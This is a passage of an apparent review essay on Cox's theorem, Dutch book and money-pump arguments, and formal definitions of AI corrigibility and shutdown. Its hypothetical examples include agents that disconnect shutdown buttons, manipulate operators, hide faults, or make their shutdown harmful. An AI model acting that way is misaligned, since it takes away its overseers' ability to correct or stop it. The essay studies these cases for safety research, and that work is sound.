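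Vague statements raise a similar problem. If Jim is five feet eleven, "Jim is tall" may be only partly true however much we know about him, whereas "Jim is over six feet tall" is either true or false even if we have only seen him sitting down. Van Horn limits the theorem to statements that are either true or false, and suggests replacing vague ones with precise statements such as "Mary said that Jim is tall". A reasoner can then use Mary's remark as evidence, but this does not give "Jim is tall" a plausibility.

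Van Horn answers more directly that he set out to extend classical logic and did not try to cover intuitionistic logic. That is a reasonable aim, but it does not refute Colyvan's conclusion.

### Repairs and their costs

Several authors have tried to recover Cox's conclusion from conditions that are easier to accept than density.

Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, use a condition called refinability, under which a reasoner who has given one statement a plausibility of 3/5 must be able to introduce a new statement with that plausibility anywhere else in her model. In Halpern's system, she could divide outcome a of the second group into two cases and give the first a plausibility of 3/5 given a. This creates the missing chain of 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, and the system becomes inconsistent. Arnborg and Sjödin would treat that inconsistency as a defect in the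 system.

Refinability is enough to recover standard probability if there are finitely many plausibility values and any two are comparable. It is not enough when there are infinitely many values, as Arnborg and Sjödin showed with a counterexample. They could have added assumptions to exclude it, but instead accepted a broader theory in which probabilities can be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. A lottery over all the whole numbers could then give each number the same infinitesimal probability. An agent that strictly maximizes expected utility can ignore infinitesimal differences in probability.

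Arnborg and Sjödin also consider plausibilities that cannot be compared. They represent these with a set of probability distributions, and count one event as more plausible than another only if every distribution in the set agrees. This allows part of what Shafer wanted, but it needs a separate assumption about how incomparable plausibilities behave. Arnborg and Sjödin had no compelling argument for that assumption in 2003, but later proved a version of it for a broad class of systems. They also warn that users of such a general theory may define things they cannot understand, and that even simple calculations become difficult.

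Terenin and Draper replace density with the condition that any consistent system for one experiment must extend to repetitions of it. One roll of a die has only six outcomes, but the plausibility of getting a six every time falls from 1/6 to 1/36 to 1/216 as the rolls continue. Repetition and negation therefore produce values arbitrarily close to zero and to certainty. They also add a continuity condition, which requires that if a growing sequence of events approaches some event, their plausibilities approach its plausibility. They then derive the strict increase of F, which Van Horn had to assume, and show that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

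They describe the repetition condition as "even more powerful" than Paris's density assumption, so its advantage is that it seems more natural. It suits dice and coins very well but is a poor fit for Cox's example about sums of cubes. The unknown number there would be the same in every repetition, so it is hard to say what several independent trials would be.

Van Horn's 2017 theorem departs further from Cox's assumptions. Its four requirements concern equivalent statements, new definitions, irrelevant information and implication, and none of them involves density or the functions F and S.

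Suppose the premise allows n cases and a statement is true in m of them. Van Horn's proof defines a new term for each case and then discards the old terms. The statement now says only that the true case is one of the first m of n labelled cases, so its plausibility can depend only on m and n. He then adds the irrelevant information that exactly one of k other cases holds. This multiplies both m and n by k, and since the plausibility must not change, it can depend only on the ratio m/n. Different ratios get different plausibilities because the requirement on implication makes a statement less plausible than a weaker one that it implies.

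The same requirement rules out a finite scale of belief. If each statement in a chain implies the next but is not implied by it, plausibility rises at every step, and such a chain can have any length. Van Horn therefore derives infinitely many degrees of belief from a condition much harder to dispute than density.

In return, the reasoner has to express all her information in the premise as true-or-false statements. To give rain a probability of 0.7, she might describe ten mutually exclusive background conditions and state that seven of them bring rain. Van Horn shows that such constructions can approximate many distributions, but he doesn't settle whether every kind of vague or partial evidence fits this form. If the premise contains no information about a basic statement, the theorem gives that statement a probability of 1/2, the starting point Cox had rejected. The theorem applies directly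 only to finite problems and treats infinite ones as limits.

The search for better axioms has continued. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) proposes a set that would fix both the starting values of probabilities and the rules for calculating with them. It defines the probability of A as the evidence for A divided by the evidence for "A or not A". The axioms give statements equal probabilities when no evidence favours one over another. Someone who rejects that principle, or who doubts that evidence can be measured, has little reason to accept the result. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) describes probability as the best available tool for quantified inductive reasoning, but adds that no formalization of such reasoning is universally accepted.

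### The work that technical assumptions do

A uniqueness proof can depend heavily on its technical assumptions. Halpern points out that if F is associative everywhere and has continuous second derivatives, it must be multiplication on some scale. This holds whether or not F has anything to do with belief. The smoothness assumption in Cox's original proof seems to be there only for mathematical convenience, but it also excludes a serious rival, the minimum, which has a kink where its two inputs are equal.

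People easily leave out such conditions when they summarize the theorem. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* credits Cox with three assumptions: degrees of belief are real numbers, they agree with classical logic when everything is certain, and equivalent lines of reasoning give the same result. Halpern's twelve-outcome system meets all three, because the conflicting calculations never apply to the same statement within it.

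The same kind of gap has appeared in other proofs. Halpern used his twelve-outcome example to refute part of Terrence Fine's theorem about comparing probabilities without assigning numbers to them. Halpern also reports that Jean-Claude Falmagne found a similar error in a utility model of choice and knew of at least two more in psychology. In each case the author derived an equation for some values and then solved it as if it held for all of them. Any derivation of corrigibility from axioms would also have to justify that step.

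## Betting, accuracy and money-pump arguments

Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability by proving that anyone who breaks them incurs a penalty that she herself must recognize as a loss, and that anyone who follows them never incurs it. Unlike Cox's argument, his needs no function F and no dense scale of plausibilities. But critics have disputed the choice of penalty as much as they have disputed Cox's assumptions.

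### The Dutch book

De Finetti measured a degree of belief, or credence, by a price. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. An agent's credence in rain is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell that ticket.

An agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 0.60 for each of two tickets, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. She spends 1.20 and gets back 1, so she loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that the agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. If both credences are 0.4, the bookmaker buys the two tickets from her for 0.80 in total and she has to pay out 1, so she again loses 0.20.

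The same argument works against other violations. Someone might have a credence of 0.3 in a home win, 0.2 in a draw and 0.6 in "a win or a draw". She will buy the combined ticket for 0.60 and sell the two separate ones for a total of 0.50. The payouts cancel whatever the result, so she loses 0.10.

By the Dutch book theorem, there is a Dutch book against any agent whose credences violate the axioms of probability. The converse is that there is none if her credences obey the axioms. Without the converse, the theorem would give little reason to obey the axioms, because agents who obey them might also be open to a sure loss. The converse holds because, when prices equal probabilities, every bet has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite collection of bets. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain.

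The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that incoherent credences, those that violate the axioms, can also lead to guaranteed gains. The agent who values both weather tickets at 0.60 would sell them at that price too, and a customer who bought both would pay her 1.20 and collect 1. If the sure loss counts against her credences, the sure gain ought to count in their favour. One reply is to include bets that the agent considers better than fair. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would gladly buy both tickets at 0.40 each and make a certain 0.20. Coherent agents can therefore make sure gains as well, but only incoherent agents will accept a sure loss.

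A more obvious objection is that the agent could refuse to bet. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, discusses a reply by Brian Skyrms, who treated the bookmaker as a way to dramatize an underlying fault, which is that the agent values the same thing differently under different descriptions. She values two tickets at 1.20 in total and a guaranteed payment of 1 at 1, although the tickets together amount to a guaranteed payment of 1. Joyce accepted this reading but still thought it inadequate, because the inconsistency is in how she values bets. Losing money gives her a practical reason to change her credences, but it does not show that they represent the world badly.

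### Scoring credences for accuracy

De Finetti also had a version without a bookmaker. As Joyce describes it, a miser receives a dollar for assigning a number to each of several statements, and repays part of it when she learns which statements are true. A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The repayment depends on the squared difference between her number and that value. Adding up the squared errors for rain and no rain gives these penalties:

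| Numbers for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The second row has a lower penalty than the first in both kinds of weather, and the fourth has a lower penalty than the third. We can see why by plotting each pair of numbers as a point. The two possible truths are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the line between them. The penalty is the squared distance from the agent's point to the corner that turns out to be true. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. The path between these two points meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's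 theorem the squared distance to either corner is 0.02 greater from (0.6, 0.6) than from (0.5, 0.5).

Joyce used this result to replace the practical argument with one about truth. He held that someone with partial beliefs should aim for high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods, and so already cares about accuracy. His task was harder than de Finetti's in one respect, because he had to show that his scoring rule measured inaccuracy. Otherwise, a person who cared only about accuracy could ignore it. De Finetti could pick any scoring rule he liked, since a miser wants to keep her money under all of them. Joyce proposed constraints on reasonable measures of inaccuracy and argued that, under any measure that meets them, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible world.

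In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved a similar result for a broad class of penalties. A scoring rule is proper if people always expect the lowest penalty from reporting their real credence. Under squared error, which is proper, someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. Under any continuous proper rule, each incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores strictly better in every case.

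They also proved the converse, that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every case. A forecaster with coherent credences expects a strictly lower penalty from her own forecast than from any other, which would be impossible if another forecast never did worse.

The argument needs the restriction to proper rules. Predd and colleagues show that if the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and truth, instead of its square, forecasters can lower their expected penalty by exaggerating. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.47 for reporting 0.65. There is also no longer a case against (0.6, 0.6), which gets a penalty of 1 whether or not it rains, as (0.5, 0.5) does. For any pair of forecasts, the penalties for a wet day and a dry day add up to 2, so reducing one raises the other.

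Critics can object that this argument is circular, because the definition of a proper rule weights the two possible penalties by p and 1 − p, which is already a probability calculation. Joyce had made a similar complaint about an earlier argument by Roger Rosenkrantz, which assumed that people should minimize their expected inaccuracy. Expectations make sense only for someone whose credences obey the rules of probability, so they cannot help to justify those rules. John Norton, who argues in *Why Not Bayes* that inductive inference has no universal rules, also regards the scoring-rule argument as circular. The theorem is still useful to anyone who accepts squared error for independent reasons, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that credences should behave like probabilities.

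### Different prices for buying and selling

The bookmaker and the miser's game both require one number for each statement, as Cox's theorem does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities, de Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. C. A. B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a full theory without it.

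The assumption is reasonable when the chances are known. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, describes an urn of 100 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest yellow. A sensible bettor will pay up to 0.70 for a ticket that returns 1 if the next marble is yellow. But if she knows only that at least 40 marbles are yellow and at least 40 are red, she might buy a ticket on either color for 0.40 or less, sell one for 0.60 or more, and decline to trade at prices in between.

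Nobody can make a Dutch book against her. If a bookmaker sells her both tickets, she pays at most 0.80 and collects 1. If he buys both, she receives at least 1.20 and pays out 1. Yet she has no single probability for yellow. She also has a preferential gap between the ticket and 0.50 in cash, because she prefers neither and still would if the cash were increased by a cent.

A theorem much like de Finetti's covers such agents. Their buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probabilities. For the urn, the set could contain every probability of yellow from 0.4 to 0.6, or just 0.4 and 0.6, and the buying prices would be the same. One-way prices can therefore come from several sets, unlike a complete list of two-way prices, which determines a single probability function.

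Prices for simple bets may leave out even more. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, describes a football fan who judges that a win is no more likely than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgements limit the probability of a win to between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw to between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss to between 0 and 1/3. Someone who knows only those limits cannot recover the fan's judgements, because the limits also allow a probability of 1/3 for a win and 1/2 for a draw. A gamble that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lowest expected value of 0 under the fan's judgements, but −1/6 under the limits alone.

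Walley shows that buying prices for every gamble, including mixed ones like this, pick out a single set of probabilities, provided that the set includes its boundary and everything between its members. Dropping the single price therefore still leaves a unique result, but that result is now a set. Walley went on to recommend even more general models, such as partial preference orderings, because even a full list of prices can fail to show whether someone strictly prefers one gamble to another.

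### Money pumps and expected utility

Dutch books test beliefs. Money pumps apply the same method to preferences, and their target is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved about expected utility. An agent's preferences between lotteries match an expected utility calculation if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One is Completeness. The others are:

- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
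- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when each comes mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse.

The theorem gives no reason to accept its axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to give one by showing that agents who violate them will pay for something they could have kept for free. He claims that the argument succeeds for the first three axioms and nearly succeeds for Continuity.

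His opening example is a job candidate in 1955 with cyclic preferences. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. She starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges her $20 for each swap to a post she prefers. After three swaps she has her original contract again and is $60 poorer.

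A candidate who saw this coming would stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. The dean begins by asking for $20 to leave her with the full professorship and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would swap the full post for the assistant one. Turning down the associate post would therefore leave her as an assistant, which she likes less than being an associate, so she would accept the associate post. Refusing to pay at the start would then make her an associate professor. She prefers the full post even at a cost of $20, so she pays, although she could have kept it without paying by refusing all three offers.

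### The dispute over Completeness

A preferential gap is harder to exploit than a preference cycle. Suppose an agent has an apple and has no preference between it and an orange, even if one of them costs a cent. A trader could persuade the agent to give up the apple, then offer it a choice between the orange and the apple minus a cent. The trader gains a cent if the agent takes the apple, but the agent's preferences also allow it to choose the orange.

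Gustafsson's answer is a pump that works on cautious agents. He argues that an agent should never pass up an option if doing so might leave it with something worse and cannot leave it with anything it prefers. The trader then makes up to four offers, and stops as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Keep the apple and pay one cent.
2. Keep the apple and pay two cents.
3. Swap the apple for the orange.
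4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay one cent.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the apple for nothing. At the fourth offer it might choose either way, because it has a gap between the apple and the orange minus a cent. Refusing the third offer risks ending with the orange minus a cent and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the free orange, so it would accept. At the second offer it is therefore in effect choosing between the free orange and the apple minus two cents, and again it might choose either. Refusing the first offer risks ending with the apple minus two cents and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the apple minus one cent, so it accepts and pays a cent for the apple it already had.

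Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that the agent can escape the money pump by adopting a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent with this policy won't pay two cents for the apple after refusing to pay one, or pay for an orange after refusing a free one. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to a free apple or a free orange, so the agent has no reason to pay the cent.

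Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards. Such an agent passes up an option only if it expects to reach another that is no worse, which it can then choose.

The policy violates an assumption that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. On his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. An option it has already turned down is like a sunk cost, so the agent should ignore the first offer when it considers the second. This is a serious point about rationality, but Thornley is predicting how artificial agents will behave. If a designer could train an agent to take into account the options it had refused, nobody could money-pump it, even if its policy were irrational.

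Such an agent is not an expected utility maximizer, as its behaviour in single choices shows. It always takes a free apple over an apple that costs a cent, but it may pick either way between the orange and each of these apples. A maximizer that was willing to pick either way in both comparisons would have to give the orange the same utility as each apple, and so would have no preference between the two apples.

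The dispute matters for corrigibility because AI safety researchers have often used money pumps to predict that advanced agents will maximize expected utility, and will therefore tend to resist shutdown. Many of them cited "coherence theorems", which they said show that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another available strategy. Thornley found that none of the theorems they cited proves this. Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

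A commenter on Thornley's post replied with a small theorem: if an agent has a price for every swap between possible worlds and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycles of length three. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out cycles is much weaker than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The commenter acknowledged that his setup assumed Completeness, since it gave the agent a price for every swap. He agreed that no coherence theorem exists in Thornley's sense, though he thought that the definition was odd and that earlier authors had not meant to claim so much.

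Thornley is right that existing money-pump arguments do not show that an agent must satisfy Completeness if it can take its past refusals into account. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume Completeness, so they do not apply to an agent without it either. These arguments therefore do not rule out the designs, discussed later, that achieve corrigibility by giving up Completeness.

### Who bears the penalty for incorrigibility

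A de Finetti-style argument for corrigibility would need a loss that every incorrigible agent incurs and every corrigible agent avoids. The agent would also have to care about this loss, as a bettor cares about money or Joyce's believer cares about accuracy.

The delivery agent does better by its own measure if it disconnects its shutdown button. If its programmers gave it the wrong goal, the principal (the person or group whose corrections the agent is meant to accept) bears the loss. An appeal to the agent's own interest would therefore give it a reason to keep resisting. Designers could penalize resistance in the agent's score, but Soares and colleagues rejected that remedy.

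We could address the argument to the principal instead, who does bear the loss and usually decides which agent to build. Suppose that, to the principal, a working agent is worth 100, a faulty one −100, and one that has shut down 0. Suppose also that the principal presses the button exactly when the agent is faulty. Compliant and resistant agents are then both worth 100 when they work, but when they are faulty, the compliant agent is worth 0 and the resistant one −100. The resistant agent is never better for the principal and sometimes worse, as a dominance argument requires.

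The Dutch book argument for compliance fails if the operators can make mistakes. When they press the button on a working agent, compliance gives them 0 and resistance gives them 100. Compliance is then the better policy only if more than half of their presses are correct, though the threshold changes with the stakes. That may be a very good reason to build compliant agents, but it depends on estimates of the operators' reliability, whereas a Dutch book guarantees a loss in every case.

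Even with perfect operators, the argument would not single out one formalism, because any two designs that shut down on command and otherwise work equally well give the operators the same results. To separate them, a theorem would need a further penalty, perhaps for manipulating the operators or for building successors that ignore the shutdown button, and a definition of those failures precise enough to score them.

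Money pumps could still help eliminate candidate formalizations. An agent that would give up one parcel to disconnect its shutdown button and another to reconnect it could end up with the button connected as before and two fewer parcels. Because the loss is the agent's own, a designer could reject the formalism behind it without first settling what corrigibility means.

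## Competing definitions of corrigibility

To derive corrigibility from axioms, researchers must first settle what it means. Since 2015 they have added conditions to the original list, removed others, and proposed several exact definitions that conflict in particular cases.

### Longer and shorter lists

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found a gap in the 2015 list by simulating a car factory. The agent running it can build petrol or electric cars, and people press a button when they want petrol production to stop. The agent gets 2 points for each petrol car it builds before the press and loses 2 points for each one it builds afterwards, while an electric car always earns it 1 point. Holtman gave the agent utility indifference, a correction term that makes it expect equal utility whether or not anyone presses the button.

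In one run, the equipment for electric cars was due to fail a few steps after the button press. The agent could have prevented this by giving up one car, but it planned as if nobody would ever press the button, so it didn't. After the press it built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle. Having no incentive to prevent or cause the press had not been enough to keep the agent useful after it, so Holtman added a sixth desideratum, that the agent should have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for minimally successful shutdown behaviour. In later work he described an agent that provably meets all six desiderata but is still less corrigible than people would like.

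Elliott Thornley's shorter definition, as Thorstad sets it out, requires the agent to shut down when someone presses a button, not to try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise to pursue goals competently. Thorstad changes this definition in three ways. Any request to shut down counts, with or without a button. The conditions apply only in stated circumstances, such as when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The agent is also allowed to cause a shutdown request.

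| Condition | Soares and colleagues | Holtman | Thornley | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down on command | Yes | Yes | Yes | In stated circumstances |
| Do not prevent the command | Yes | Yes | Yes | In stated circumstances |
| Do not cause the command | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Build only obedient successors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maintain equipment for shutdown | No | Yes | No | No |
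| Otherwise | Maximize U_N | Maximize U_N | Pursue goals competently | Pursue goals competently |

A shorter list of conditions doesn't contradict a longer one, because it only admits more agents. But anyone who thinks an agent should ask to be shut down before a catastrophe must reject the condition that forbids it from causing the shutdown command. The last row also matters, because an agent that maximizes U_N has complete preferences, while an agent with preferential gaps doesn't and might still pursue its goals competently.

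The word has also spread beyond shutdown. In a 2021 survey of its meanings, Holtman noted that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had used it in 2017 for agents that actively help people correct them, with conditions very different from those about shutdown buttons. An agent could fit one meaning but not the other, for example by asking excellent questions that help people work out what they want while resisting every change to its own goal. By then, Holtman had mostly stopped using the word in his technical papers.

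### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) replaced the list with a definition precise enough to prove theorems from. In its model, an AI system makes a decision, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the system makes a second decision. The system and any subagents then either shut down or carry on. The human's utility U depends on the result, with zero as a neutral level. The decision to obey and the shutdown itself are separate events, because a system that has built disobedient subagents may be unable to shut down fully even if it decides to obey.

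Write H = 0 for a request to shut down and S = 0 for an actual shutdown. A policy, meaning a rule for what the system does in each situation, is **shutdown instructable** if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that we impose the request on the model, so the system must obey even requests that this human would never make.
- **Vigilance:** with probability 1, the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect less utility from letting the system continue than from shutting it down.
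- **Caution:** E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down leaves the human no worse off than the neutral level.

Vigilance is a property of the human, but the system has to ensure it, for instance by not hiding its plans. A vigilant human may still request shutdown more often than necessary. Caution is also needed because a system that took over every ventilator in a hospital could make its own shutdown so harmful that even a vigilant human would leave it running.

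These conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero, a property Carey and Everitt call "beneficial". When continuing would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks the system to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy's expected utility is therefore at least that of shutdown, which caution guarantees is at least zero.

The definition covers most of the informal list from 2015, but it is less strict about manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The human benefits overall, so vigilance does not require the human to ask it to stop. The definition also has no counterpart to Desideratum 3 or 5. If shutdown is harmless, a system that always shuts down immediately meets all three conditions without doing any work.

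More fundamentally, the 2015 desiderata concern the agent's incentives, while shutdown instructability concerns what happens when a particular system interacts with a particular human. The same chatbot could therefore satisfy shutdown instructability with an attentive user but not with a careless one. Carey and Everitt accept this because people can test behaviour without access to a system's internals.

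### Which definitions imply which

Carey and Everitt compare their definition, shutdown instructability, with two others. A policy is **shutdown aligned** if the system shuts down whenever continuing would be worse given the human's information, whether or not the human asks. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says. It is not shutdown instructable, but it is shutdown aligned because it can still infer what the user wants and so stops when it should.

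**Non-obstruction** comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who suggested it as an underlying reason for wanting corrigibility. A policy is non-obstructive if the human would do at least as well with it as with shutdown under each of a range of alternative values, taking into account how the human's behaviour would change with those values. The contrary chatbot fails this test because, if its user came to care only about being obeyed, the user's expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 from shutdown.

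| A policy that is | is also | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned | No further condition |
| Shutdown instructable | Beneficial | No further condition |
| Shutdown aligned | Beneficial | It is cautious |
| Shutdown aligned | Weakly shutdown instructable | It is cautious, does not always shut down, controls whether it shuts down, and is uncertain about the human's values |
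| Obedient and vigilance-ensuring | Non-obstructive | The changes in values and behaviour keep the human vigilant |
| Non-obstructive under all such changes | Obedient and vigilance-ensuring | No further condition |

"Weakly" means the system obeys every request the human actually makes, but might ignore one they would never make. The table simplifies the uncertainty condition, which says the system must think shutdown might be better whenever the human isn't vigilant or asks for shutdown.

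The last two rows together resemble May's theorem, because two separately motivated descriptions pick out the same policies. They partly settle Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Vigilance is built into the range of changes, so the equivalence offers little to someone who doubts that vigilance is the right standard. Non-obstruction also doesn't require caution, so a non-obstructive system can still make itself indispensable. Finally, the theorem picks out a whole class of policies and leaves open which design should produce them.

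Meeting the 2015 desiderata does not make an agent beneficial. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that, in a one-step shutdown game, some policies do net harm even though they satisfy every desideratum except the one about successors, which does not apply there. This can happen when a robot is obedient but its operator never notices the damage. Other policies violate the desiderata but do good on balance, as when a disobedient robot happens to have a good goal. The paper's proposed design produces a net benefit if the operator is vigilant and shutdown is harmless on average.

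Some definitions are weaker. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting shutdown as long as it eventually shuts down, even if it resists for a while or improperly influences the decision.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines corrigibility as a property of a goal. Suppose we promise an agent that, in any future states we choose, its goal will survive the updates its principal sends through designated channels. The goal is corrigible if no such promise would change which actions are optimal. The earlier delivery agent's goal fails this test. Its best option was to disconnect the button, for 95 points, but the promise makes leaving the button alone worth 100, so the agent would no longer disconnect it.

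Because Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of update, the definition can conflict with Holtman's sixth desideratum. Suppose the factory agent protects its electric-car equipment only because it expects a press. It would stop protecting the equipment after the promise, so its goal is not corrigible under Hudson's definition. Holtman's repair avoids the conflict because it penalizes the agent for losing the equipment whether or not a press is coming.

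### Measuring the principal's power

Turner also proposed a numerical measure of how far a human can change an AI system's policy. It is the greatest possible mutual information between the policy the human follows now and the policy the AI follows at some later time:

max I(human's policy now; AI's policy later)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the human could adopt. If the human can reliably install any of eight policies, the measure is 3 bits. It is 0 if the AI disables the terminal people use to change it, or if the AI manipulates people into installing the same policy whatever they wanted.

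Turner himself pointed out several flaws. An AI that killed the human immediately after accepting a correction could score highly. So could one that adopted the opposite of every policy the human specified, because mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the policies. Such a relabelling doesn't change how many corrections are possible, but it can change whether the AI does what the human asked.

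Max Harms proposed a different measure in 2024, based on the idea that a corrigible agent empowers its principal. Harms defined power as the difference between two expected values. Let v be the values by which we judge the outcome, and v′ another set of values drawn at random from the same fixed distribution. Then

power = E[v(outcome) if the action follows v] − E[v(outcome) if the action follows v′].

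In both terms, anything else that reveals the principal's values, such as a facial expression, reflects v′. This separates having power from getting what one wants. Suppose a restaurant customer is equally likely to prefer soup or curry, and gets 10 points for the preferred dish and 0 for the other. A waiter who brings what she orders gives her 10 points if her order follows v and 5 on average if it follows v′, so her power is the difference, 5. A waiter who ignores her order and chooses based on her facial expression gives her 5 on average in both cases, so her power is 0, even though in practice she would always get the dish she prefers.

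Harms then defined a policy's empowerment as the principal's expected power under it, minus their expected power if the AI did nothing. To discourage brainwashing, he multiplied this by a similarity score between 0 and 1:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity of the principal's values to what they would be if the AI did nothing.

The similarity score penalizes good influence along with bad. An AI that taught its principal some history of philosophy might change her values, and would lose points for it. Harms acknowledged this and said he knew of no better formula.

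A year later he reported a much worse flaw in the definition of power. Its second term has a minus sign, so an agent can increase power by making that term as low as possible. In the second term the order and the face always agree, because both reflect v′. Consider a third waiter, who serves something worth −100 to any customer whose order matches her face, and otherwise brings what she ordered:

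| Waiter | Value if the order follows v | Value if the order follows v′ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings what she orders | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Goes by her face | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Spoils the meal if order and face match | −45 | −100 | 55 |

The third waiter scores highest, even though real customers usually order what they want, so they would get the spoiled meal. An agent that maximized this measure would have a reason to make the world terrible for people who act according to their values.

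Harms considered dropping the second term, which would rank the three waiters correctly, with scores of 10, 5 and −45. But he worried that an agent given an ambiguous instruction would then pursue whatever most values have in common, such as gaining power. A more complicated fix kept the minus sign and, he thought, did not clearly capture what power means. He recommended discarding the formalism, having warned from the start that it was wrong and that nobody should put it at the centre of training.

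*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) argues for building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. This informal proposal does not depend on the formula, but an axiom needs an exact definition of empowerment, and Harms no longer has one he trusts.

### Opposite verdicts on one robot

This example is not from the literature. At the start of each shift, a warehouse robot has a 40 per cent chance of a fault that only it can detect. A shift is worth 20 points to the operator if the robot works properly, −100 if it works with the fault, and 0 if it shuts down. The operator presses the shutdown button only when a warning light comes on, and the robot controls the light. The robot always shuts down after a press.

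The robot could follow either the "warn" policy, where it turns on the light whenever it has the fault, or the "stay silent" policy, where it never turns on the light.

Thornley's formal model compares the robot's actions by the probability of a press. That probability is 0 if the robot does nothing and 40 per cent if it warns. Warning therefore counts as causing a press, so "warn" fails and "stay silent" passes.

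Shutdown instructability reverses both verdicts. Obedience and caution hold under either policy, so the result depends on vigilance. Under "warn", the operator learns from the light when continuing is worth −100, and she presses. When the light is off, continuing is worth 20, and she is right not to press. Under "stay silent", she learns nothing, and continuing has an expected value of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28, so she is not vigilant when she fails to press.

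| Definition | Warn | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley's shutdown problem | Fails | Passes |
| Shutdown instructability | Passes | Fails |
| Thorstad's version, if it covers this job | Passes | Passes |
| Turner's measure | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Turner's measure cannot separate the policies because the operator could switch the robot off or leave it running under both.

Defenders of Thornley's list could reply that the robot was only trying to inform the operator, and that the press was a side effect. The verdict then depends on what the robot was trying to do, and his three conditions do not define trying. Still, each definition permits conduct that the other rules out for a good reason. The ban on causing a press, for example, rules out turning on the light when nothing is wrong, which a robot that gained something from shutdown might do. Shutdown instructability would allow this, since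 a vigilant human may stop the system more often than necessary.

### Words without agreed meanings

Some of the disagreement comes from terms that the lists use but do not define.

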